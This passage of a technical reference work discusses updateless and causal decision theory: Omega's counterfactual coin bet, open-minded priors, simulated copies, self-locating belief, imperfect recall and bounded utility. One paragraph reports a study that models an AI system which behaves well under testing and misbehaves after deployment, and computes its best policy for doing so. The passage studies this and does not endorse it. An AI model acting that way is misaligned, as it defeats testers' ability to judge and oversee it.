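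Slepnev's argument implies that this agent would also want to write a successor that reasons differently than it does. The proposer accepts this and suggests the agent could bind itself where that seems worthwhile. Soto replies that the agent would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose bad ones. He also doubts that other agents would give up the advantage they could get by ignoring some of their own calculations.

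### Is there a rule for what to ignore?

Soto argues that no rule can tell every agent, whatever it believes, which information its actions should depend on. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who watches the other car and swerves if necessary will never crash, but if the other driver knows this, they will keep going and win. A driver committed to going straight might frighten the other into swerving, or might hit someone who has made the same commitment. Whether you should respond to what the other driver does depends on what they are like, and you have to judge that from what you believed before you found out.

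If an agent learns everything first and then lets the facts determine which of them it uses, others can still exploit it. The agent can avoid this only by making that choice independently of the facts, which means fixing its policy without them. Soto adds that thinking about another player's incentives is already a way of learning about that player, so agents may rush to commit before they have thought at all.

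Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, they never need to stay ignorant unless someone perversely punishes them for knowing things. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to news as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch. The response may not be the best one for that branch, but the agent never accepted that as the test of a rational choice.

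Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that he had sometimes caricatured them as scared. He objects that an agent has to use its prior to decide which actions will depend on what it learns, before it knows whether that dependence will help. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and may then fail to coordinate.

Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent that has already settled on a prior. Such an agent can look at the coin, or compute the digit, and still pay. But the reply gives no reason to choose one prior over another, which is what Soto asks for.

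The best policy by the prior sometimes uses extra information. Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and a coin has a 75 percent chance of landing heads when the lamp is on and a 25 percent chance when it is off. Omega asks for $1 on tails, and on heads it gives the agent $2 if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only when the lamp is on is worth 62.5 cents if Omega keeps the lamp's state fixed when it makes its prediction. If Omega instead imagines that the lamp would have been off on tails, it predicts a refusal and withholds the prize, so the agent does better to always pay. How much an agent should ignore therefore depends partly on what Omega changes when it imagines the other result.

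### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also omit a possibility because the agent never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes two ways to respond when a new possibility comes to mind. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of the possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

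In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees what she would do and responds in its own interest, while a "crazy" one drives straight regardless. Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy if the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, because it swerves | −10 | −10*p* |
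| Swerve | −1, because it dares | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if *p* is above one tenth. Suppose Alice has only ever thought of normal predictors, so she plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. She realizes that some predictors might be crazy only after it dares. A closed-minded Alice drives on and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began, and swerves if it is above one tenth.

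She is still updateless, because she doesn't count the move as evidence that the predictor is crazy. If she decides that *p* should have been 5 percent, she drives on, even though a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. She accepts the crash for the same reason a UDT agent pays Omega on tails.

Being open-minded lets others exploit Alice. A normal predictor can dare so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, which gets her −1 when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this and follow the best policy by its revised prior, and they prefer to follow the best policy. If *p* is one half, for example, swerving gets Alice −1, while daring gets her −5 on average.

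Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier described the rush to commit in games like Chicken, pressed this point in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*. If agents revise their priors whenever they meet strange behavior, others can behave strangely to influence them. A co-author replied that this only gives others an incentive to make agents aware of things they would have wanted to consider anyway. That is a fair answer if the agent gives each new possibility the right weight. But an opponent can choose which possibilities to bring up, and Macé and colleagues leave the weighting rule to some other theory.

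The same reasoning applies to No-mega, the being that rewards people who would refuse Omega. An open-minded agent that first hears of No-mega after the coin has landed has to decide what prior probability it should have given each being, and it may then refuse to pay Omega.

### Lizards in the prior

An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, but a broad prior may include some very odd worlds. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If their reward is larger than what Omega offers, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega. It still refuses after years without seeing a lizard, because its observations don't change the weights it gives to worlds.

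Dai replied in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that ordinary agents have this problem too. Someone with a strong enough prior belief in a god who rewards people after death for avoiding apples will never eat one. Dai thought that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight. Demski answered that the problem is worse for UDT. He seems right about Lizard World, which an updating agent can rule out by noticing that it is on Earth. When another reader suggested that worlds rewarding a policy might cancel out worlds punishing it, Demski admitted overstating his case but doubted that everything would cancel.

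Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying on tails. UDT recommends paying forever. Over fifty years the agent would pay $260,000, against a counterfactual $26 million. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though Dai had no objection to paying. One remedy would be for the agent to update on each fact slowly, so that it still pays on new coins but eventually stops paying on the old one. Demski doesn't insist on this remedy. Its drawback is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't.

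Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed that UDT agents would not modify themselves either. He has since sketched, in *Understanding Trust*, some basic results about when agents using versions of UDT would preserve their own properties. His better argument for learning is that people are still working out which prior they endorse, and it would be strange to fix a policy now using a guess they expect to improve. This seems to justify updating on what one learns about how to set priors, while still setting aside how Omega's coin landed.

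### Learning what one values

UDT agents usually go back to old beliefs while keeping their present utility function. One critic finds this suspicious, since an agent that has set aside even its knowledge of who and where it is may have no way of knowing what it cares about.

Demski shows that an updateless agent can sometimes learn its own values. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two worlds. In one, it really values rainbows, and a world full of them is worth 100. In the other, it values puppies, which are harder to make, and a world full of them is worth 90. The agent will find out which world it is in before it acts. In the table's middle column, it cares only about what happens in its own world. In the right-hand column, whatever it values in one world counts equally in the other.

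| Policy | Values concern its own world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever it finds it values | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If the agent's values concern only its own world, it does best to find out what it values and make that. If they concern both worlds, it makes rainbows even after discovering that it values puppies, because rainbows are worth more under its prior, which also counts the values it might have had.

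The result also depends on how the agent compares the two sets of values. If a world full of puppies counted as 110 instead of 90, the best policy in the right-hand column would be to make puppies in both worlds. Neither set of values determines how many rainbows are worth a puppy, and there is no standard way to decide.

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as about the possibilities they face. Someone who discovers that they care about animals more than they thought would hardly keep eating meat because their younger self had thought that discovery unlikely. They would more likely say that their younger self was mistaken about what mattered, and few people think that someone who expected a coin to land heads made that kind of mistake.

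## Can a causal decision theorist end up paying?

A CDT agent refuses to pay Omega because it is certain that the coin fell tails, but that certainty may be unjustified. Omega could learn what someone would do on hearing "tails" by building an exact copy of them, telling the copy that the coin fell tails, and seeing whether it pays. If Omega does this, an agent that hears "tails" could be the original, with $100 to lose, or the copy, whose answer decides whether the original gets $10,000. An agent that takes both possibilities seriously can have purely causal reasons to pay.

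### What the copy causes

Cooper and colleagues introduce the argument with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. An agent looking at the boxes gives even odds to being the simulation and to being real. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

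0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and a CDT agent takes one box. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal both suggested this in the mid-2000s.)

Omega's game works the same way. Suppose Omega tosses the coin first and runs the copy only if it lands heads. Omega then makes its request exactly once per game, to the copy on heads and to the original on tails, so the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half. Paying is worth

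0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

which is also what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. The CDT agent agrees with UDT here even though it has updated on everything it knows. It pays because the word "tails" told it less than it seemed to. As a copy in a game where the coin fell heads, it would have heard the same word.

The date of the prediction also stops mattering if the blackmailer predicts by running the agent's old source code. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday would otherwise still give in to a blackmailer who works from that code, but now it can't tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy. Suppose the blackmailer's virus would do exactly $150 million of damage. If the agent is the copy, refusing saves the original at least the $100 million ransom. If it is the original, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. At even credence, the expected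 value of refusing is at least $25 million higher than that of paying.

These calculations all assume that the copy cares what the original receives. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) reaches the same $499,500 and states this assumption explicitly. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it answers, so a simulation that cares only about itself has nothing to gain from either choice. A selfish agent should therefore choose as if it were certain of being the original, and under CDT it takes both boxes.

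For Omega's game, let *k* be the value the copy puts on a dollar for the original, as a fraction of the value the original puts on it. If the copy runs only on heads, the agent pays when

*k* · *b* > *c*

where *b* is the prize and *c* the cost. This has the same form as the condition for an agent that gives the heads world a partial weight *w*, and with Nesov's sums the threshold is again 1 percent. But *w* measured concern for a world the agent had ruled out, whereas *k* measures concern for another person who, if the agent is the copy, really exists. Such concern is easier to defend, and it comes for free when the money goes to something both of them want, such as a hospital.

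Neal finds it bizarre to imagine a copy without this sympathy, since its thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. He adds that if "me" excludes people who merely resemble me, it may also exclude the person I will be in a minute. An egoist can reply that the copy's future self grows out of the copy but the original doesn't, so the copy can care about its future self without caring about the original. A thoroughly selfish CDT agent can therefore still refuse to pay.

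### Thirding and halfing

Suppose instead that Omega runs the copy before the toss, so a copy exists whichever way the coin lands. Omega now makes the request once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the agent needs a self-locating belief, a belief about which of these three situations it is in.

| Who hears the request | What paying causes | Credence by thirding | Credence by halfing |
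|---|---|---|---|
| The copy, and the coin lands heads | The original gains *b* | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The copy, and the coin lands tails | Nothing | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The original, after tails | The original loses *c* | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Thirders say she should give heads a probability of one third, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads. Halfers say one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirding assigns credence to each situation in proportion to how often it is expected to occur, while halfing divides credence between the worlds first and then among the situations within each world.

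With thirding, paying is worth (*b* − *c*)/3. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth (*b* − *c*)/2. These values always have the same sign, so a CDT agent that uses thirding pays exactly when a UDT agent does. With halfing, paying is worth *b*/2 − *c*/4, so the agent pays whenever the prize is more than half the cost. If Omega offers $60 on heads and asks for $100 on tails, the policy of paying loses an average of $20 a game. The thirder values paying at about −$13 and refuses, but the halfer values it at $5 and pays.

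Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a CDT thirder always gets the highest expected payout in additive games, while a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. A game is additive if each choice adds its own amount to the total, whatever the agent chooses at other times, and doesn't affect what the agent later faces. In his example, Beauty gets 3 for pressing Left if the coin landed heads, and 2 for each time she presses Right if it landed tails. The halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left and averages 1.5 a game, although pressing Right would average 2.

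Omega's game is additive as long as a single copy determines the prize, so the result applies to it. A halfer could also get the right answer by switching to EDT. She would then treat her payment as evidence that the copy and the original both pay, and value it at (*b* − *c*)/2. Conitzer describes another additive game, with two different kinds of waking, in which even a halfer who uses EDT gets the wrong answer.

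Simulation can also model a predictor that makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues consider a Newcomb predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. A thirder assigns a probability of one third to being the simulation and values one-boxing at about $332,667 more than two-boxing. A halfer assigns one quarter and gets a difference of $249,250, so both take one box. Before the game, the expected advantage of one-boxing is $499,000. This is one and a half times the thirder's figure because the agent faces the boxes one and a half times per game on average.

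### Changing one choice at a time

The same factor of one and a half separates (*b* − *c*)/3 from (*b* − *c*)/2 in Omega's game, and it reflects a general rule. Let *p* be the probability of paying under the agent's policy, U the expected utility of that policy beforehand, and N the expected number of times the agent hears the request. For a CDT agent that uses thirding,

dU/d*p* = N × (value of paying − value of refusing)

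The left side is the rate at which the whole policy improves as the agent becomes slightly more likely to pay every time. The right side comes from changing one choice while the others stay the same. The two sides are equal for tiny changes because the effect of two changes happening together is negligible.

No small change to the best policy improves on it, so changing a single choice can't either. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for agents that may face the same choice several times without remembering the earlier times. If such an agent expects to follow the best policy, under CDT with thirding it has no reason to depart from that policy. A policy with this property is called a CDT equilibrium, because the agent's choices at different times are best responses to one another, as in a game between several players.

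*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that can be told as a story about a forgetful driver. His road has three identical exits, and he can't remember how many he has already passed. Leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving at either of the first two is worth nothing. His best policy is to drive on at each exit with a probability of 20/27, about 74 percent, which earns him 1.83 on average. At that probability, what he gains by driving on at the first two exits equals what he loses by driving past the third, so he has no reason to change it.

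A driver who always takes the first exit also has no reason to change his policy. If he drove on just this once, he would expect to leave at the second exit, which is also worth nothing. His policy is therefore an equilibrium, even though it earns him zero. Piccione and Rubinstein's result shows that the best policy is an equilibrium, but an agent can settle on a different one.

### Getting stuck

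Suppose that on heads Omega runs three copies of the agent instead of one, and awards the prize if most of them pay. An agent that expects its other copies to refuse can't change the majority by paying. Paying could only lose it $100 on tails, so it refuses. Every copy reasons the same way, and the agent earns nothing.

An agent that is certain its other copies will pay also refuses, because a majority will pay whether or not it does. So always paying is not an equilibrium. The best policy is to pay with a probability of about 99.8 percent, which earns four cents more on average than always paying. Neal finds the same pattern in Newcomb's problem with three simulations, where the best policy is to take one box about 99.98 percent of the time, for a gain of eight cents. By his formula, always taking both boxes is also an equilibrium, but it earns $1,000 instead of a million.

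Conitzer's Three Awakenings game shows that a CDT agent can go wrong even when nobody disputes its self-locating beliefs. Beauty wakes on three days, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she assumes she presses the same button on both other days. Whichever button that is, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left. So she presses Right every day and gets $100, though pressing Left every day would have earned her $200. Letting her randomise helps only in part. The best policy is then to press Right about 15 percent of the time, for an average of $221. This policy is an equilibrium, but so is always pressing Right.

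A UDT agent avoids these traps if it can compare whole policies. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. CDT equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so an agent can search for one by making small improvements until none are left. Finding an equilibrium is probably easier than finding the best policy, though still hard in the worst case. Determining whether any equilibrium reaches a given payoff is also NP-hard.

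The 2026 study tested this on 61 problems. Some model a tester who runs an AI system in simulation before letting it act for real. In the simplest, the system gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. After deployment, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a first test with a probability of 80 percent and, if the system passes, a second with the same probability. The system's best policy is to behave well about 55 percent of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. Always misbehaving earns an average of 2 but is still an equilibrium, because a system that expects to fail the next test gains little by passing this one.

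A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished on only 28 percent of the 61 problems. Gradient descent, which looks only for an equilibrium, succeeded on 72 percent. A version of regret matching, a technique used in strong poker programs, succeeded on 90 percent. On one simulation problem with about 13,000 nodes, the solver took more than four minutes and regret matching took about one second. Among the cases reported in detail, whenever the solver finished, the equilibria found by the faster methods were also the best policies. This suggests that these methods may get stuck at bad equilibria less often than the small examples imply. However, Tewolde, Zhang and their colleagues also constructed a problem where all the faster methods end up at an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

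### Which predictions can simulations imitate?

The argument so far requires a predictor that runs copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how many other kinds of prediction an agent could treat as if they came from copies. They describe a prediction with a dependence function F(*p*), which gives the probability that the predictor acts in a certain way when the agent's policy is to pay, cooperate or take one box with probability *p*. If the predictor runs one copy and does what that copy does, F(*p*) = *p*. If it runs three copies and follows the majority, F(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

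A fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly when F and 1 − F are both polynomials in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients. This covers some functions that don't look like simulation. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide on two separate wakings and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Someone who simulated Dorothea three times, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise, would cooperate with the same probability. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulations, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of them and 1/7 to being herself.

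Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Three policies are CDT equilibria for her.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | |
| About 36 percent | 1.68 | The worst of all her policies |
| About 88 percent | 2.19 | The best of all her policies |

A predictor that runs a fixed number of simulations cannot implement some other functions. For example, it cannot always fill a box for an agent who decides by tossing a fair coin and never fill it for an agent whose choice is settled. The simulations of the coin-tosser would sometimes all make the same choice, and the predictor could not then tell the two agents apart.

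If F is continuous, simulations can at least approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the original problem. But an approximation can have tiny ripples, each of which can create a new equilibrium, so an unlucky series of approximations can lead to many policies besides the best one.

If F is differentiable, a better method is available. CDT with thirding depends only on how the outcome responds to small changes around the policy the agent expects to follow, so the imagined simulations need to match F only near that policy. Cooper and colleagues show that this is always possible, and that the best policy is then always an equilibrium. They also reach this result without simulations, by having the agent give more credence to being the parts of the world that respond more strongly to its policy. They call this method Generalised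 Generalised Thirding.

Jumps in F cause serious trouble. Suppose a predictor pays $100 to anyone whose policy is to choose Left exactly half the time and nothing to anyone else, and the agent also gets $1 for actually choosing Left. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. A CDT agent will stick to this policy only if it is indifferent between Left and Right. As itself it prefers Left by $1, so it would have to believe that choosing Left would cost it just enough in its role as the prediction to cancel this out. If the bonus rises to $2, the same beliefs no longer make it indifferent. The agent could adjust them, but whether it is itself or the prediction doesn't depend on the size of the bonus.

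Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in at least one problem with a discontinuous F, the best policy is not an equilibrium under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. A reasonable theory here assigns some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, treats that copy's choice as the agent's own, and assigns no credence to situations that can't arise.

The simulations also have to randomise independently of the agent. In another example from the paper, each of two boxes costs $1 to take, and the predictor puts $3 in the one that a simulation of the agent doesn't take. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, the agent does best by taking a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If their coins always agree, the agent should take neither box, but a CDT agent that gives any credence to being real will always want the box the simulation is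 less likely to have taken.

### Predicting without a copy

Nesov doesn't say that Omega simulates anyone, and many predictors wouldn't need to. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, where they worship and which books they have read. A predictor with access to library records or bowling scores might guess people's choices in Newcomb's problem with 80 percent accuracy. Nobody in the town has reason to think they are a simulation, so under CDT they should take both boxes. If Omega predicted in this way, a CDT agent would refuse to pay. An updateless agent that treated its policy as evidence about the prediction would expect paying to be worth $2,950 more than refusing, so it would pay the $100.

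Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts, because their choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He concludes that CDT is right about every version of Newcomb's problem, recommending two boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories and one box when it simulates them. On this view, Omega would be a simulator, since it is very reliable.

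But that step doesn't hold for every agent. Anyone who can read code can perfectly predict a two-line program that always refuses, without running it. Neal is writing about humans, and he also assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would feel nothing, and who knows that they feel something, can conclude that they are the original.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction even if Omega simulates nobody. Perhaps whether something counts as you depends only on how it behaves or functions. If so, anything that is sure to act exactly as you do is as good as a copy, and you might be it. This would extend the argument to many more predictors, but it is much harder to believe than the original. When Omega runs a copy, the copy hears the word "tails" and wonders what to do. But if Omega only reads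 the agent's code and writes "will pay" in a notebook, it is hard to see how the agent could be that entry.

The probabilities also become arbitrary. Suppose the Newcomb predictor is right 75 percent of the time. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent, a thirder's credence in being the simulation is one third. If it always simulates the agent but does the opposite of what the simulation does a quarter of the time, the credence is one half. One-boxing is better in both cases, and its expected advantage multiplied by the average number of choices per game is $499,000 in each. If the predictor really does run simulations, the agent could in principle find out which description is true. But if it simulates nobody, both descriptions are fictions, and no fact could settle whether the agent's credence should be one third or one half.

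The fact that a belief leads to a good policy also doesn't count in its favor. Conitzer adds a coin toss to his Three Awakenings game, so that Beauty plays it with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise plays a simple game that pays $100 each time she presses Left. If she has the correct odds, she presses Right every time and averages $99. If she mistakenly reverses them and thinks the simple game is 99 percent likely, she presses Left and averages $201.

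## How does a bounded utility function change the answer?

A CDT agent refuses to pay Omega whether or not its utility function is bounded. Having ruled out heads, it compares keeping its money with having $100 less, and every utility function that prefers more money to less ranks these the same way. (The exception is an agent that thinks it may be a simulation Omega is running.)

A UDT agent does have to ask what the prize is worth, because it keeps the heads world in its sum. Let *W* be the agent's wealth before the deal and *u*(*w*) the utility of having *w* dollars. As before, *p* is the prior probability of heads, *b* the prize and *c* the cost. For a reliable Omega, paying is the better policy when

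*p* · [*u*(*W* + *b*) − *u*(*W*)] > (1 − *p*) · [*u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − *c*)]

(This condition and the worked figures below are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

### A prize that can only be worth so much

A convenient bounded function is *u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*w*/*k*), where exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to a power. An agent with no money has a utility of 0, and its utility approaches 1 as it gets richer but never reaches it. The constant *k* sets how quickly utility rises, since each further *k* dollars closes about 63 percent of the remaining distance to 1.

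Both sides of the condition then contain the factor exp(−*W*/*k*), which cancels. With a fair coin, the agent pays when

1 − exp(−*b*/*k*) > exp(*c*/*k*) − 1

The two sides measure the prize and the cost as fractions of the agent's distance from its maximum utility.

| *k* | Gain from $10,000 on heads | Loss from $100 on tails | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.632 | 0.010 | Pay |
| $1,000 | 1.000 | 0.105 | Pay |
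| $200 | 1.000 | 0.649 | Pay |
| $100 | 1.000 | 1.718 | Refuse |

The answer switches where exp(100/*k*) is about 2, or *k* is about $144. Below that, the agent refuses on a fair coin however large the prize is. With a *k* of $100, for example, losing $100 is 1.7 times as bad as becoming infinitely rich would be good.

For almost everyone, $100 is a small fraction of *k*, so a bound doesn't change UDT's usual verdict. The bound matters when the cost is a large fraction of *k*. With a fair coin, this agent will give up at most 0.693*k* on tails, however much Omega offers on heads. If *k* is $1 million, that limit is $693,000.

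An agent can value each extra dollar less than the last without having a bounded utility function. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, for example, it rises slowly but has no maximum, so some prize is always large enough to justify a payment that leaves the agent with some money. Such an agent with $110 gives up $100 for any prize above $1,100. Only an upper bound on utility can make a payment like this too large for any prize to justify.

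Whether it matters how well things are already going depends on the shape of the function.

| Utility of wealth *w* | The agent pays on the usual terms if | Effect of being richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−*w*/*k*) | *k* is above about $144 | None |
| *w*/(*w* + *k*) | *W* + *k* is above about $202 | More willing to pay |
| *w* up to a cap, then flat | *W* is more than $100 below the cap | Less willing near the cap |

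An agent with a bounded utility function can never gain more than the difference between its present utility and the maximum. This limit also applies to the version in which Omega asks for fifteen murders and offers the secret of safe artificial intelligence. If the coin is fair, the agent agrees only if the improvement from the future it expects anyway to the best possible one outweighs the harm of the murders. If the agent already expects a good future, that improvement may be too small.

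A UDT agent that refuses because of a bound reasons differently from a CDT agent. It would also have turned down the bet before the toss, and wouldn't sign a contract to pay. A CDT agent with the same utility function and a *k* of $1,000 would sign, then regret it on tails.

A bound also changes the answer when Omega returns every week because of the same coin toss, as in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. If utility is proportional to money, UDT recommends paying every time. If the agent instead applies the exponential function to its total gains or losses in each world, then with a *k* of $1,000 its best policy is to pay once, and with a *k* of $100,000 it is to pay for 46 weeks. The agent stops without ever updating on the coin, because each further prize adds less utility than the one before and each further payment subtracts more.

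### Worlds that never drop out

A bound on utility matters more when the prior contains very strange worlds, because a UDT agent keeps giving them weight whatever it observes. In the exponential example, the bound seems like only a minor adjustment for agents who are easily satisfied.

In Demski's Lizard World, lizards reward policies of ordinary updating. If the prior probability of Lizard World is one in a billion instead of one half, and utility is proportional to money, a reward there of more than about $5 trillion outweighs Omega's deal on Earth and makes refusing the better policy. Lowering the probability further doesn't solve the problem, because the lizards can offer a larger reward to make up for it.

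If the utility function is bounded, a world with prior probability *q* can change the comparison between two policies by at most *q* · *M*, where *M* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility in a world. For an agent with a *k* of $1,000, Omega's deal is worth about 0.447 of the agent's distance from maximum utility, and no reward is worth more than that full distance. If the agent has the same wealth in both worlds, it refuses Omega only if the lizards have a prior probability of at least 31 percent.

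The bound protects the agent less if the lizards also punish. An agent with $5,000 and a *k* of $1,000 is very close to its maximum utility, so it has far more to lose than to gain. Lizards that ruin everyone who would pay Omega, and make everyone else as rich as they like, need a prior probability of only 0.3 percent to make refusing the better policy. In general, a bound helps only if *M* isn't enormous compared with what is at stake in ordinary decisions. For someone whose utility function covers the fate of galaxies, $100 might be a trillionth of *M* or less, and a world with a prior probability of one in a billion could still determine whether they pay.

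In a note on his example, Demski mentions another way a bound might help. The lizards may be responding to behavior in many worlds, of which Earth is only one. If the total reward they can give the agent is limited, its behavior on Earth may account for only a small part of it. But he adds that the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents that reject such deals in every world, so that accepting one on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

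Demski also suggests a different remedy, in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain over their weights. A hypothesis that demands influence over what the agent does everywhere might count as greedy, and a fair bargain might give it less. This would limit the influence of strange worlds without bounding utility. But it is only a suggestion, and Demski leaves open how the bargaining would work. A utility bound has the advantage that its effect is easy to calculate.

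### When there is no expected utility to compare

A CDT agent rules out Lizard World by updating, but unbounded utility can still cause it problems. If its prior is broad enough, some strange hypotheses will always fit everything it has seen, and its expected utilities may then not exist.

The basic result comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent gives an input to an unknown environment and cares about the number that comes out. It has tested some inputs already. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits those tests, each with a positive probability, and some program can calculate a positive lower limit for these probabilities. The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities grow:

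1. List all programs in order, and let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs produces. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each of these record-setting programs, there is a hypothesis that agrees with all the tests so far and then gives an output with at least that much utility.
3. The lower limits on the probabilities of these hypotheses shrink at a computable rate, so infinitely often the utility is larger than one divided by the probability.
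4. Each time this happens, probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a value.

A bounded utility function always has well-defined expected utilities, because the sums converge. In this setting, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended this to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The expected utility of any policy is infinite or undefined if a program can find perceptions of ever higher utility, and undefined if one can find perceptions of both ever higher and ever lower utility. The theorem applies after any finite series of observations, so learning more doesn't solve the problem. The conclusion that a CDT agent refuses to pay Omega assumes a short list of possibilities. With this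 kind of prior and an unbounded utility function, the agent can't conclude that refusing is worth more than paying, because neither has a finite expected utility.

De Blanc's later theorem covers utility functions that depend only on what the agent perceives, which he calls perhaps his most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends themselves. UDT assigns utility to the histories of whole worlds, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, though de Blanc thinks the argument might extend to other functions. He says the agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by considering fewer hypotheses or by having a utility function that no program can compute. For instance, if the utility of a series of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but its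 expected value would be finite. He thinks a bounded function may be the simplest solution.

A bound makes expected utilities exist, but it doesn't guarantee a best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on day *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, while never pressing it is worth 0. Utility stays between 0 and 1, yet whichever day the agent picks, the next day would be better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments. It therefore requires the utility function to be continuous as well as bounded. Roughly, two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button example fails this test because pressing on day one million is worth almost 1 and never pressing is worth 0, even though the two histories are identical until that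 day.

Unbounded utility also causes trouble outside priors over programs. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function. Suppose there is a sequence of prizes, such as prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, where a coin toss between nothing and the next prize is always better than the prize you have. Now consider a lottery with these odds.

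| Prize | Nothing | 1 | 3 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

If we replace every result, including nothing, with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up, each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the two lotteries have exactly the same odds, so the lottery would have to be better than itself. The chance of winning 1 is half the old chance of winning nothing, or one quarter, and the chance of winning 3 is half of one quarter. The chance of winning nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to one half, as before.

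If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose a gamble's results are worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Grouping the first result with the second, the third with the fourth and so on makes every group bad on average. Leaving the first on its own and grouping the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on makes every group good on average. An agent that accepts any mixture of good gambles and rejects any mixture of bad ones would have to both accept and reject this gamble.

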